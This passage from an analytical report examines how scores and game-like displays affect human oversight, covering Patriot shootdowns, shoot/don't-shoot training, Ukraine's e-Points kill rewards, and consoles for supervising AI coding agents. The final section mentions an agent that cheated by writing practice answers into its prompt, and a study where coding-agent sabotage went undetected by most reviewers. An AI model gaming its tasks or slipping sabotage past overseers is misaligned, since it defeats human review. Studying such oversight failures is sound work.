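The cues did not make people's first decisions after an interruption significantly faster. For complex decisions, the typical time was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, but times varied too much to rule out chance. For simple decisions, it was 5 seconds with cues and 4 without. The improvement in scores may therefore have come from better decisions or from quicker ones at other points in the mission. The mission score can't be used to tell which, because it combines speed with results and does not count misses and false alarms separately.

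Most participants (88%) did not notice the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a sign that the system was unobtrusive, and suggest that the cues may still have influenced people who were not aware of them. But if people did not notice a flashing box, the researchers need stronger evidence that it caused the improvement.

This approach suits an overseer because it offers no points to chase. The cue shows where to look and leaves the decision to the person. However, it can only flag events that the software has already identified as important, so it would not help with a harmful action that the software classifies as routine. People can also look straight at a change without noticing it. The eye tracker would then record the glance, and the cue would never appear.

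## What game-based training teaches about speed and restraint

Operators who train on a simulator form habits that depend on which cases it presents and what it rewards. They bring those habits to the job, where a habit that scored well in training can be dangerous, even if the two consoles look identical.

### How a simulator teaches a habit

Suppose a trainee practises on a simulator in which contacts appear on a map and the trainee must decide whether to fire at them. The simulator awards points for destroying hostile contacts quickly. To keep the session busy, its designer has made 90% of the contacts hostile, compared with only 5% in the field. The trainee learns what hostile contacts look like, but also learns to expect nearly every contact to be hostile.

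Now an ambiguous cue appears, such as an aircraft turning towards the operator's position. Suppose 60% of hostile contacts and 20% of harmless ones do this, so a hostile contact is three times as likely to turn this way as a harmless one.

| Out of 1,000 contacts | Simulator | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 900 | 50 |
| Harmless | 100 | 950 |
| Hostile and showing the cue | 540 | 30 |
| Harmless and showing the cue | 20 | 190 |
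| Chance that a contact showing the cue is hostile | 96% | 14% |

A trainee who fires whenever the cue appears is wrong once in 28 shots on the simulator and about six times in seven in the field. The cue is equally informative in both settings, and the trainee reads it equally well. To be 96% sure in the field, as on the simulator, the trainee would need a cue that is 513 times as likely to appear with a hostile contact as with a non-hostile one.

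### Patriot in 2003

In 2003, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's later study of how Patriot crews came to make such mistakes.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and became very confident in it. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

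The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first shootdown. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

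The inquiry found that crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on generic threats, not on the specific threats in Iraq or on identifying false alarms. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) also list false targets as something Patriot simulators did not train for.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, close to the ten-second veto that Cummings describes. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them.) They may be counting from different moments, such as when the symbol appeared and when the system was ready to fire. The difference matters because a crew with a minute might have had time to wait for the Tornado's flight path to change, and the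 British inquiry concluded that the system would probably then have reclassified the aircraft.

The second shootdown followed an attempt to make the system safer. According to Hawley, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired again, so they kept the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false missile on the screen. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher could fire by itself, and one fired at the false missile. While searching for it, the interceptor found and shot down the F/A-18.

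The officer had misunderstood or forgotten what the system would do. Practice with this combination of settings might have fixed that, but practice at telling friendly aircraft from missiles would not have.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Training faults | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms | Crews learned set drills, which did not prepare them for an unfamiliar combination of settings |
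| System faults | The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad; the Tornado's identification equipment had failed; the battery lacked some identification codes and a direct link to headquarters | Interference created a false missile; automatic mode gave operators few ways to influence what happened next |

*Machine Failing* (2024) emphasises the system faults. It groups the Patriot cases with the *Vincennes* shootdown and a 2017 collision involving the USS *McCain* to argue that flawed procurement and software development contribute to military accidents. Hawley thinks the system faults partly caused the training faults. Designers automated most of the job without working out what was left for the operator, so trainers had no clear idea what to teach. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the order. Hawley considered this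 unfair because he thought the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do.

There is a case for the way the Army trained Patriot operators. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system and operators who trust it. Hawley agrees that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed in such an attack.

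The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days during the 2003 Iraq war, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 of those flights, but US crews made only 11 engagements in total, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a very small error rate per flight can produce a large share of mistaken shots.

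In 2004, Hawley's team recommended redesigning the operator's job so that people really make the final decision to fire, and giving crews much more expertise. The Defense Science Board agreed, and Hawley quotes its advice to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* identifies loss of effective control as the main human failing in the Patriot cases, meaning that the system, rather than its operators, was making the decisions.

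The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to check the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen the training much. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) had already warned that replaying the errors of 2003 would not be enough, because the next surprise would probably be different. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors were still too frequent in a 2006 test of upgraded software. The crews were also poorly trained, so the test does not show how well the software would have worked with better-trained crews.

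Two shootdowns can't show how much the training contributed, since nobody knows what a differently trained crew would have done with the same screen. Hawley also had a stake in the explanation because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the British inquiry, which had given no such warning, reached a similar conclusion about training.

### Practising when not to shoot

Researchers can test restraint more directly by presenting participants with both threats and harmless people. *Feasibility of a Non-Anticipatory, Random-Action Target System to Improve Shooting Performance* describes the trade-off for soldiers and police, who may hit a friend if they fire too readily or be too late to stop an attacker if they hesitate. A useful experiment therefore has to measure both errors.

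*Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* reports on 24 people who trained against live role-players using non-lethal ammunition. Before the training, seven of them fired on an unarmed person. Afterwards none did, and all 24 still fired on the attacker, so there was no sign that they had simply become reluctant to shoot.

That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and people may have done better the second time because they knew what to expect from the test. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the article reports. Its test result matches what the formula would give if 17 people had improved, but only seven could have. With seven, a change this one-sided would happen by chance about once in 64 times, which is still fairly unlikely. With only 24 people, the true rate of mistaken shots after training could be as high as about 12%.

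*Shoot or Don't Shoot?* compared two kinds of training for police cadets, who fired live ammunition in response to video scenarios before and after training. One group received traditional firearms training, which taught them to hit a geometric shape as quickly as possible. The other group practised where to look and what to attend to, and made better decisions about whether to shoot. Only the traditional group improved on a separate test that scored fast, accurate hits on a target. Each group seemed to improve at what it had practised, and someone who looked only at the target scores would have picked the wrong training for real encounters.

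That split did not appear in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, a laboratory experiment that repeated a related study with second-year cadets. The researchers had fixed their plans in advance. Both groups improved on the target test by similar amounts. In the scenarios, both were already close to the maximum score, so their scores are weak evidence about which training prevents more mistaken shots. The cadets trained in attention did carry out their responses better afterwards.

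A cheaper approach is to use a simple computer task to train people's general ability to stop themselves from responding. Earlier studies had reported success with this. *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* tested an online version adapted to military judgment in a randomised trial, again with plans fixed in advance. People who trained improved on a flanker task, which tests the ability to ignore distractions, but not on a shoot/don't-shoot task, even though the training was designed with that kind of decision in mind.

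*When failure is not an option*, which sets out a method for training police, argues that practice has to resemble the real job closely, and distinguishes such practice from general "brain training". This could explain why the role-players seemed to help where the computer task did not, but only the experiment with role-players lacked a comparison group, so its success is less certain than the computer task's failure.

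Restraint also requires different actions on different consoles. In a shoot/don't-shoot exercise, a person shows restraint by doing nothing. A Patriot operator can do the same in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode has to notice the problem and intervene before the missile hits. Training people not to pull a trigger might not prepare them for that at all, and a trainee who learns to freeze when unsure would let the shot go ahead.

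### A detective game about second thoughts

Games can also teach people to question their first impressions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, paid for several such games through its Sirius programme. In one, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour caught up in a company's fraud.

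Throughout the story, the player must make judgments on limited evidence. Some of these judgments invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. At the end of each level, experts explain the biases, and the player gets personal feedback on where they showed bias and then does practice problems. One lesson is that the best way to test a rule such as "if P, then Q" is to look for a P without a Q, because finding more Ps with Qs can never prove the rule.

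Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared two of these games with training videos on the same biases. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the laboratory session and 196 completed a follow-up eight weeks later. In the second, which covered three different biases, 238 people completed the laboratory session and 192 completed a follow-up 12 weeks later. The researchers scored people on questions designed to elicit each bias.

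| Fall in overall bias score | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

The game's advantage in the second experiment was no longer quite statistically significant at the follow-up. Everyone received either a game or a video, so some of the fall could have come from taking the test more than once. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random. But the games lasted about an hour, twice as long as the videos, and included practice and personal feedback that the videos lacked. A plain exercise with the same practice and feedback might have worked just as well.

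The researchers also tested the games with and without a score and found no significant difference in how much they reduced bias. This may be the most interesting result for a console designer, since it suggests that the score wasn't what made the games work, though it doesn't rule out a modest effect from scoring.

Video watchers were initially better than game players at naming and recognising the biases, but their own answers were more biased. Testing only whether people could define confirmation bias would therefore have made the video look like the better training.

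### From the game to a business decision

Critics of this kind of training have long doubted that people apply it when nobody reminds them to. Some have also warned that it could interfere with rules of thumb that usually work well. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tried to answer both objections in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*.

Graduate students at the business school HEC Paris signed up to play the Terry Hughes game. In an ordinary class, with different teachers and no mention of the game, they worked on a case about a motor racing team. Each student had to decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure or withdraw at a considerable cost. The researchers had adapted the case from an existing one modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and it looked inconclusive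 by itself. A second showed races without failures. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had played the game before doing the case and 108 had not. Racing was the wrong choice, but most students in both groups made it (58.8% of the trained students and 72.2% of the others). The article describes the trained students as 29% less likely to race, but these percentages give a reduction of about 19%.

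Students chose their own sessions instead of being randomly assigned. Those who played before the case did slightly better on a test of careful reasoning, either because of the game or because they were already more careful. To check for self-selection, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who played within three days of the case, before or after, since these students should have been more alike. The gap was larger than in the full sample, with 48.0% of the trained students choosing to race and 72.7% of the others. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though the group had only 94 people and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

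It is hard to tell whether the training made students more discerning or just more cautious. Withdrawing was the right answer for everyone, so the researchers could count misses but not false alarms. If the game had made students more inclined to withdraw from any race, including safe ones, the results would have looked the same. The researchers found that lower confidence among trained students did not explain the effect, but students could have become more cautious without losing confidence.

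The students' written reasons don't show whether the game improved their judgment or only made them more likely to withdraw. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not significantly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the fact that should have decided the case. The training may have made them less keen to defend their first idea without making them examine the evidence more closely. A second case with a sound engine, where racing was the right choice, would distinguish better judgment from a greater tendency to withdraw.

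The effect may also fade. Among the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. They did not do significantly worse than more recent players, but they did not do clearly better than untrained students either.

### Faster without more errors?

Some researchers claim instead that playing commercial action games, such as shooters, helps people decide sooner without making more errors. In the diffusion model, this would happen if players took in evidence faster. In the earlier worked example, raising the drift rate from 1 to 1.2 would let a person lower the bound from 1 to 0.83, still err 12% of the time, and decide in 0.53 units of time instead of 0.76.

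Researchers dispute whether action games produce such a gain, and they also dispute the meta-analyses of the training experiments. Comparing gamers with pilots or anyone else cannot settle the question, because people with quick perception may be more drawn to action games. Caution is also warranted because the online stopping task did not improve shoot/don't-shoot decisions, and most action games resemble supervisory control even less than that task resembled shooting.

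Even if games do make players faster at taking in evidence, a simulator with too many enemies would still teach them to expect too many threats. A player who takes in evidence 20% faster but expects nine in ten contacts to be hostile will fire too readily when only one in 20 is.

### What a trainer can change

A trainer can change the mix of cases, but a realistic mix makes training slow. If 5% of contacts are hostile, a trainee sees one hostile contact for every 19 harmless ones. At the ratio of flights to missiles in Iraq, the trainee would sit through more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Trainers need sessions with more frequent threats to teach people what a threat looks like. They could then use sessions closer to the real mix to teach how much evidence to demand before firing.

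Penalties can in principle correct for an unrealistic mix of contacts. If shooting a harmless contact is as bad as letting a hostile one through, and harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1 in the field, an operator should fire only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to come from a hostile contact as from a harmless one. On the simulator with 90% hostile contacts, the scoring would encourage the same standard only if a mistaken shot lost 171 times as many points as a missed enemy. The multiple would be 19 if half the contacts were hostile, and just under 5 if one in five were. Changing the mix is probably easier than persuading trainees to take such a large penalty seriously.

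Trainers can also penalize haste without using points. In a scenario based on the Tornado, the symbol could change from a missile to an aircraft if the crew waits 20 seconds. Other scenarios would need a real missile that hits the battery during those 20 seconds, or crews would learn that waiting is always safe.

Hawley and colleagues stress that games and simulators are not training in themselves. They found that much of the practice in air defence units resembled free play, with crews working through scenarios without close supervision or much useful feedback. They recommend deliberate practice instead, with an expert who explains why each decision was good or bad, and cite estimates that a complex job takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice to master. An hour with a detective game may teach someone to doubt a first impression, but it cannot teach an operator to recognise when a system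 has misclassified a Tornado jet.

A debriefing can reveal things that the score doesn't show. Suppose two crews hold fire on a friendly aircraft in an exercise. One noticed that it was descending towards an airfield and asked headquarters about it, while the other was still looking for the right button when the exercise ended. The simulator gives both crews full marks. To find out which crew needs more practice, the instructor has to ask them what they saw and why they waited.

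## Points and rankings in live operations

Under a Ukrainian government programme called the Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, military units earn points in combat and exchange them for equipment. Points earned on a simulator, by contrast, usually stop mattering when the exercise ends. The programme is the largest live case of scoring people who operate armed machines, though nobody set it up as an experiment.

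### From a strike to a new drone

A crew films its strike, and the unit uploads the video to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one case the article describes, the attacking drone's camera cut out as it reached a Russian soldier, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body.

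In 2026, Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, watched claimed kills being checked and counted at a Ukrainian headquarters, which he described in the *Heywood Quarterly*. Someone independently assessed each claim, according to *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'* (Parker, 2026). Confirmed kills were added to running totals for the day, week and month on a large screen in the middle of the wall. The total rose by eight in the two hours Knighton was there.

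The Defence Ministry ranks units publicly by the points they have earned, as Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. Units spend the points on Brave1 Market, a government website where they order equipment directly from manufacturers and the state pays. The first brigade to use it received its drones six days after ordering them, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. In the market's first year, units ordered $1 billion of equipment, and more than 400 units received a total of about 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic systems.

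The government classifies the value of each target, but many have become public. Ronald Alcala, a law professor at the US Military Academy, collected reported values in the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026). A unit could buy a basic attack drone for 1.3 points, which gives a sense of what each result was worth.

| Result | Points | Basic drones this would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 | 6 |
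| Soldier killed | 12 | 9 |
| Drone operator killed | 25 | 19 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 30 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | 92 |

Officials change the point values as the war changes. Killing an infantryman once earned 2 points and then 6, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, and in September 2025 the government doubled that to 12. In April 2026 the ministry announced that killing a drone operator would earn twice as much as killing an infantryman. Alcala had reported roughly that ratio three months earlier, so the announcement may have changed little. On 4 December 2026 the ministry set the reward for shooting down Russia's jet-powered attack drones at five times the reward for ordinary, piston-engined Shahed-type drones.

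### Do crews choose different targets?

Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until July 2026, told *Politico* that raising the value of infantry from 2 to 6 points doubled the number of enemies killed within a month, according to Euromaidan Press' summary. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* reports that Russian casualties in September 2025 were double those of October 2024, and partly credits the later rise to 12 points. But the new value took effect only in September, so it could have influenced at most the last month of that period.

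Fedorov also linked the rise to the more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March 2026, a month in which Ukrainian forces hit over 151,200 targets, according to The Kyiv Independent. The President of Ukraine said drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, or about 68,000 a month. If the two totals count the same things, crews were hitting more than twice as many targets of all kinds in March, and casualties could have doubled without any crew preferring soldiers to vehicles. The March figures work out at about 23 soldiers for every 100 targets, but without the same ratio for August 2025, they don't show whether crews' preferences changed.

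Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that Russia had also changed its tactics, pulling equipment back from the front and relying on small groups of infantry. He said the change in points "was dictated by the battlefield itself". If so, soldiers were already more common targets when their point value rose, and crews would have hit more of them even without the increase.

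The season matters too, since Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less cover. This makes it hard to interpret the 31% increase in casualties and destroyed weaponry between November and December 2025, which *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* (Low, 2026) attributes to competition. The scheme also gives units a reason to film and upload hits they might once have left unrecorded, so recorded hits could rise faster than real ones.

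People who follow the fighting closely think crews have changed targets. Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Business Insider that units used to concentrate on whatever was in front of them and now have a reason to pursue harder targets, including some more than 100 kilometres behind the front. In the same article, reproduced in Low (2026), *Ukraine's "e-Points" Are Steering Drone Teams Towards Higher Value Targets*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for his regiment, agrees that the points are "absolutely" changing what soldiers go after. He also calls the system a lifeline for his unit, so he is hardly neutral. Rewards this large probably do affect what crews look for, but the casualty totals can't show by how much.

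The increased reward for shooting down jet-powered drones could provide better evidence, because it took effect on a known date while the reward for another type stayed the same. Researchers would need the share of each type that crews shot down, because the number shot down would rise if Russia launched more jet-powered drones.

That change also shows how point values can distort a choice. Suppose an air defence crew has time to engage only one of two drones. It has a 50% chance of hitting an ordinary Shahed and a 15% chance of hitting a jet-powered one. Targeting the jet earns 50% more points on average, but the crew is less than a third as likely to shoot anything down. The ministry may accept that if the jets do much more damage or if crews need practice against them. If neither is true, the points would lead crews to let more drones through.

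### Striking when in doubt

Crews decide which target to pursue and how sure they must be of what it is, and the same change in points can affect both decisions. When killing a soldier earned 2 points, sending a 1.3-point drone gained points on average only if the chance of a verified kill was above 65%. That threshold fell to 22% at 6 points and 11% at 12 points. At 12 points, if drones never missed, a unit that cared only about points would attack a figure in a field who had a one-in-eight chance of being an enemy soldier.

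This assumes the drone's price stayed the same and the unit had no better use for it. It also leaves out the law, the crew's conscience and the danger of hitting their own side, which presumably all matter far more than the drone's price. But the direction of the incentive is clear, and it supports Alcala's warning that rewards could influence how soldiers perceive a situation when there is "ambiguity or doubt". Alcala does not think the programme breaks the law of armed conflict, because it rewards attacks that are already lawful.

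A count of confirmed hits cannot show whether crews have become less careful because, if the checks work, a strike on the wrong person earns no points and never enters the total. Measuring care would require counting the mistaken strikes and comparing them with the number of doubtful targets crews considered.

The soldier in The Washington Post's account threw his hands above his head when he saw the drone and began to run. He might have been panicking or trying to surrender, and a pilot approaching at speed has only a moment to decide which. The law protects someone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. The two videos can prove that the soldier died, but they may not show whether he was trying to surrender.

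Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, both US Army lawyers, are more optimistic about video in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025). They argue that crews who must document an attack to earn points for it have a reason to make sure it is lawful, and that the recordings would help investigators if it was not. They acknowledge that a unit might withhold questionable footage, or strike on incomplete intelligence to earn points. They reply that Ukraine is too short of munitions for crews to waste them on hasty strikes. That argument is weakest for the most successful units, since one verified kill buys nine basic drones.

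Competition between teams may also encourage haste. *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare* describes several teams launching drones at the last known position of two Russian soldiers, "competing for the kill". If only the team that makes the kill gets the points, this resembles the tile-guessing experiment, in which people gathered less evidence when a rival could answer first. But those players had only a few cents at stake, while a drone crew may have to act before the soldiers reach Ukrainian lines.

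Points for capture reward restraint, because a prisoner earns a unit ten times as many points as a dead soldier. A unit with a 60% chance of killing someone would earn more on average by attempting a capture with only a 7% chance of success, even if failure let the soldier escape. *Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) reports that evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot also earns more than hitting an infantry position. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine awards points for reconnaissance and logistics as well, so a unit no longer needs a high number of kills to rank high. But a crew earns no points in any of these categories for correctly deciding to leave a doubtful target alone.

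### A supply system or a game

Officials say the scheme combines central priorities with local choice. Commanders can offer more points for tackling a threat without ordering each unit to tackle it, and each unit can then spend its points on equipment that suits its part of the front. Zhluktenko says his regiment can choose the drone its operators are used to, instead of taking whatever the ministry sends. The purchases also show the ministry what soldiers find useful. In *Updated e-Points system*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a bonus for new ways of using unmanned systems, which is meant to help good tactics spread.

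Murphy (2026), in the journal *International Politics*, accepts much of this case and argues that the scheme is better understood as a way to buy and distribute equipment than as killing turned into a game. In *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (2025), Mr Fedorenko, a Ukrainian commander, similarly says he does not see the war as a game. He says that earning equipment gives his soldiers confidence that they will have the means to keep fighting.

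The scheme still has the problems of scoring, even if it is called a supply system. Al-Majdalani cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Units might send several drones at a valuable target that another team is already attacking, or neglect necessary work that earns few points. Al-Majdalani presents these as risks and does not count how often they happen.

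The ranking also reinforces itself. "The more infantry you kill, the more drones you get to kill more infantry," Fedorov told the Guardian. This may be a sensible way to distribute drones if the units that use them best get the most, but it makes a unit's rank depend partly on what it has already bought and on how many Russians are in front of it. A skilled unit on a quiet stretch of the front could rank below a mediocre one near Pokrovsk.

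Knighton admired the Ukrainians' resolve but felt uncomfortable about what the headline of Parker's article calls the "gamification of killing". Parker's article describes no mistaken strike, so Knighton's discomfort is a moral objection and not evidence of poor judgment. A defence published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences compares the scheme to the shooting competitions that armies have held for decades. The comparison is reasonable for motivation, but a competitor at a shooting range doesn't have to judge whether a target is legitimate, which is the hardest part of a drone crew's decision.

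Beehner and Poltorakov (2026), in *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War*, think the result depends on how an army uses these tools. They argue that the United States industrialised remote killing with its drone programme, that Ukraine harnessed civic energy for national survival, and that financial incentives for hitting targets in Russia's Rubicon system have corroded military discipline. Ukraine comes out best in this comparison, but Poltorakov is a major in the Ukrainian armed forces.

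Their contrast suggests that the kind of reward matters. Russia has reportedly offered $2,400 for destroying a helicopter and $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank. A soldier can spend cash on anything, whereas Ukrainian points go to the whole unit and buy only military equipment, so an individual has less to gain from a dishonest claim. But the armies also differ in leadership, supply and much else, so a comparison of three countries cannot show that cash caused the indiscipline.

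### Results and judgment

Suppose two crews each watch 20 people near the front, of whom 14 are enemy soldiers and six are civilians. The first crew attacks all 20 at once. The second waits for a clearer view, then attacks 11 of the soldiers and spares the civilians, but the other three soldiers reach cover. If every attack kills, at 12 points per soldier the first crew earns 168 points and the second earns 132. Deducting more than 6 points per civilian killed would put the second crew ahead, but only if someone found out about all six deaths.

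The gap between results and judgment is wider for someone who supervises an AI agent. A destroyed tank leaves wreckage to film, but when an overseer stops an agent from deleting a database, everything stays as it was, and it may take an investigation to establish that the deletion would have done harm. Bad decisions can also have good results. An overseer who carelessly approves 20 actions, each with a 5% chance of causing harm, has a 36% chance of seeing no harm.

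Drone crews can look for targets, but an overseer has to judge whatever the agent proposes. Ranking overseers by the number of harmful actions they catch would therefore favour whoever supervises the worst agent. Using the share they catch would be fairer, but that requires knowing how many they missed.

Ukraine's video archive could be used to score its crews more fairly. Bird and Lukomski point out that a recording lets a reviewer see the circumstances much as the person deciding saw them. A reviewer could watch the footage up to the moment of decision, without learning who was hit, and judge whether the crew had seen enough to justify attacking. Units would also have to submit footage of flights on which they held fire, which currently earn no strike points.

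## Game-like consoles for AI agents and what reviewers miss

Some programmers now supervise coding agents on consoles modelled on strategy games. These consoles help one person keep up with more agents, but it is less clear whether that person still notices when an agent is about to do something wrong.

### AgentCraft, part by part

Ido Salomon built AgentCraft because he thinks people are the bottleneck in running many agents. In a February 2026 talk, he showed a setup with 25 agents and called it "absolutely glorious" but not really scalable, because anyone managing them quickly loses track. He argued that strategy games already teach people to start tasks, see which are stuck and step in.

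AgentCraft shows each live coding session as a character on a map in the style of *Warcraft III*, with heroes for agents and peons for their sub-agents. The characters make it easy to see how many sessions are running, but a hero looks the same whether or not its agent has understood the instructions.

The map represents the user's file system, with files drawn as rooms inside directories. An agent appears in the room of the file it is working on, and the user can open a list of which agent changed what and when. This display helps the user spot two agents working in the same place, but it doesn't show whether either is doing the work correctly. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting rows from a remote database, may not appear on the map because they don't change any of these files.

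Agents often stop to ask a question or get a plan approved. AgentCraft lets the user cycle quickly through the waiting agents, a feature borrowed from strategy games. Salomon describes jumping to whichever agents need help, but doesn't mention sorting them by how much damage they could do. The user could therefore see a dangerous plan right after a trivial question, with nothing to mark the plan as riskier.

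Salomon found that fast cycling let him run more agents in parallel, "but only for a short amount of time". He could keep only so many ideas in his head before he got tired. This is one person's account of his own tool, and it includes no counts of agents or errors. However, a developer promoting a product has little reason to invent a limit.

Faster switching might be tiring because it removes the short rests users get while searching for the next request. Suppose each request takes 5 seconds to find and 25 seconds to think about. In an hour, the user handles 120 requests and spends 50 minutes thinking. If a hotkey eliminates the searching, the user can handle 144 requests but spends the whole hour thinking.

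Salomon then had the agents propose work themselves. Their proposals appear as quests, which he launches with a button. A quest shows the user one thing worth doing, but not what else might be more urgent. It could also make the result harder to judge, because the user can launch it without first working out what they want, as they would have to if they wrote the instructions themselves.

In a campaign, the user supplies only a broad goal. The agents write a plan, show it to the user, and carry it out in a container, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, while another agent supervises them. Salomon says he doesn't care what they do in there. The container limits the damage they can do while working, but any security flaw in the code they write will still be there when the code is used outside it. The user has to catch any problems from the plan and the result.

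Campaigns produce a lot of finished work, which AgentCraft collects into review bundles. Each bundle contains the changes, the reasons for them, the tasks involved, and screenshots or videos. Salomon likes being able to see what happened without spending much time. Screenshots are good evidence that a button is in the right place, but a login page looks the same whether the site stores passwords safely or in plain text. Salomon also suggests having agents do a job ten times and choosing the best version. That could work well for page layouts, but someone choosing among ten login pages by their screenshots could easily pick an unsafe one.

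Other developers have built variants. Pixel Agents draws coding agents as pixel-art characters. Tide Commander puts them on a 3D battlefield, where a "mana bar" shows how much of its working memory each agent has used. Its creator, David Alcala, promises in *Command Center for AI Coding Agents (Claude Code + Codex)* that users will never miss a completed task, but they could still miss mistakes in the work.

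A search found no controlled studies of AgentCraft or Tide Commander. Tide Commander would be convenient to test because users can switch from the battlefield view to a flat map or a plain dashboard. Researchers could show people the same agents in different views and count the errors they catch.

### The closest tests of such consoles

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a game-like console. It presents a tool, also called AgentGUI, that shows agents at desks in a pixel-art office. Eight people each read one trace, the record of what an agent did, in AgentGUI and another in a plain viewer. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace, such as how long a step took and which files the agent produced.

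People averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 93% accuracy, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the plain viewer. One person scored only 50% with the plain viewer, and without that score its average accuracy would have been about 84%. Even so, people were faster with the game-like tool and showed no sign of being less accurate.

The office may not have contributed to the result. Both tools contained the same kinds of information but organised them differently, and participants could find the answers in the tabs behind each desk. A plain tool with the same tabs might have worked just as well.

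Finding a fact is also easier than noticing that something is wrong. In one of the traces, the agent had written the answers to its practice questions into its final prompt, against its instructions. Zhao and colleagues report how well people answered the set questions, but not whether anyone noticed the cheating.

AgentGUI also has an automated manager that checks the agents' work, similar to the supervising agent in an AgentCraft campaign. With one small model, a single check raised the share of tasks completed from 44% to 78%. The scoring program only checked whether the required files were there, so the result shows that an automated supervisor can catch unfinished work but doesn't tell us whether it can catch harmful work.

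A second experiment tested a dashboard with no game theme. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 14 developers who often ran several agents at once. They frequently found that an agent had been stuck for some time, waiting for an answer, so the dashboard shows each task as a card that turns yellow and blinks when its agent needs attention.

Sixteen other developers then worked through sets of six small programming tasks, once with the dashboard and once without. With it, they completed an average of 5.69 tasks instead of 4.19, and finished 63% more tasks per minute. At their busiest, they had an average of 3.25 agents running at once, compared with 2.31 without the dashboard. They also felt they were much better at noticing when an agent had finished or needed them.

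They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. One participant, who preferred working without the dashboard, said they were "not thinking as hard" when using it. The experiment can't show whether this led to more mistakes, because Long and colleagues didn't require anyone to review the code.

The same article cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. A blinking card would probably have led these developers to the malicious code sooner, but even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted it.

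### A quicker display and the same misses

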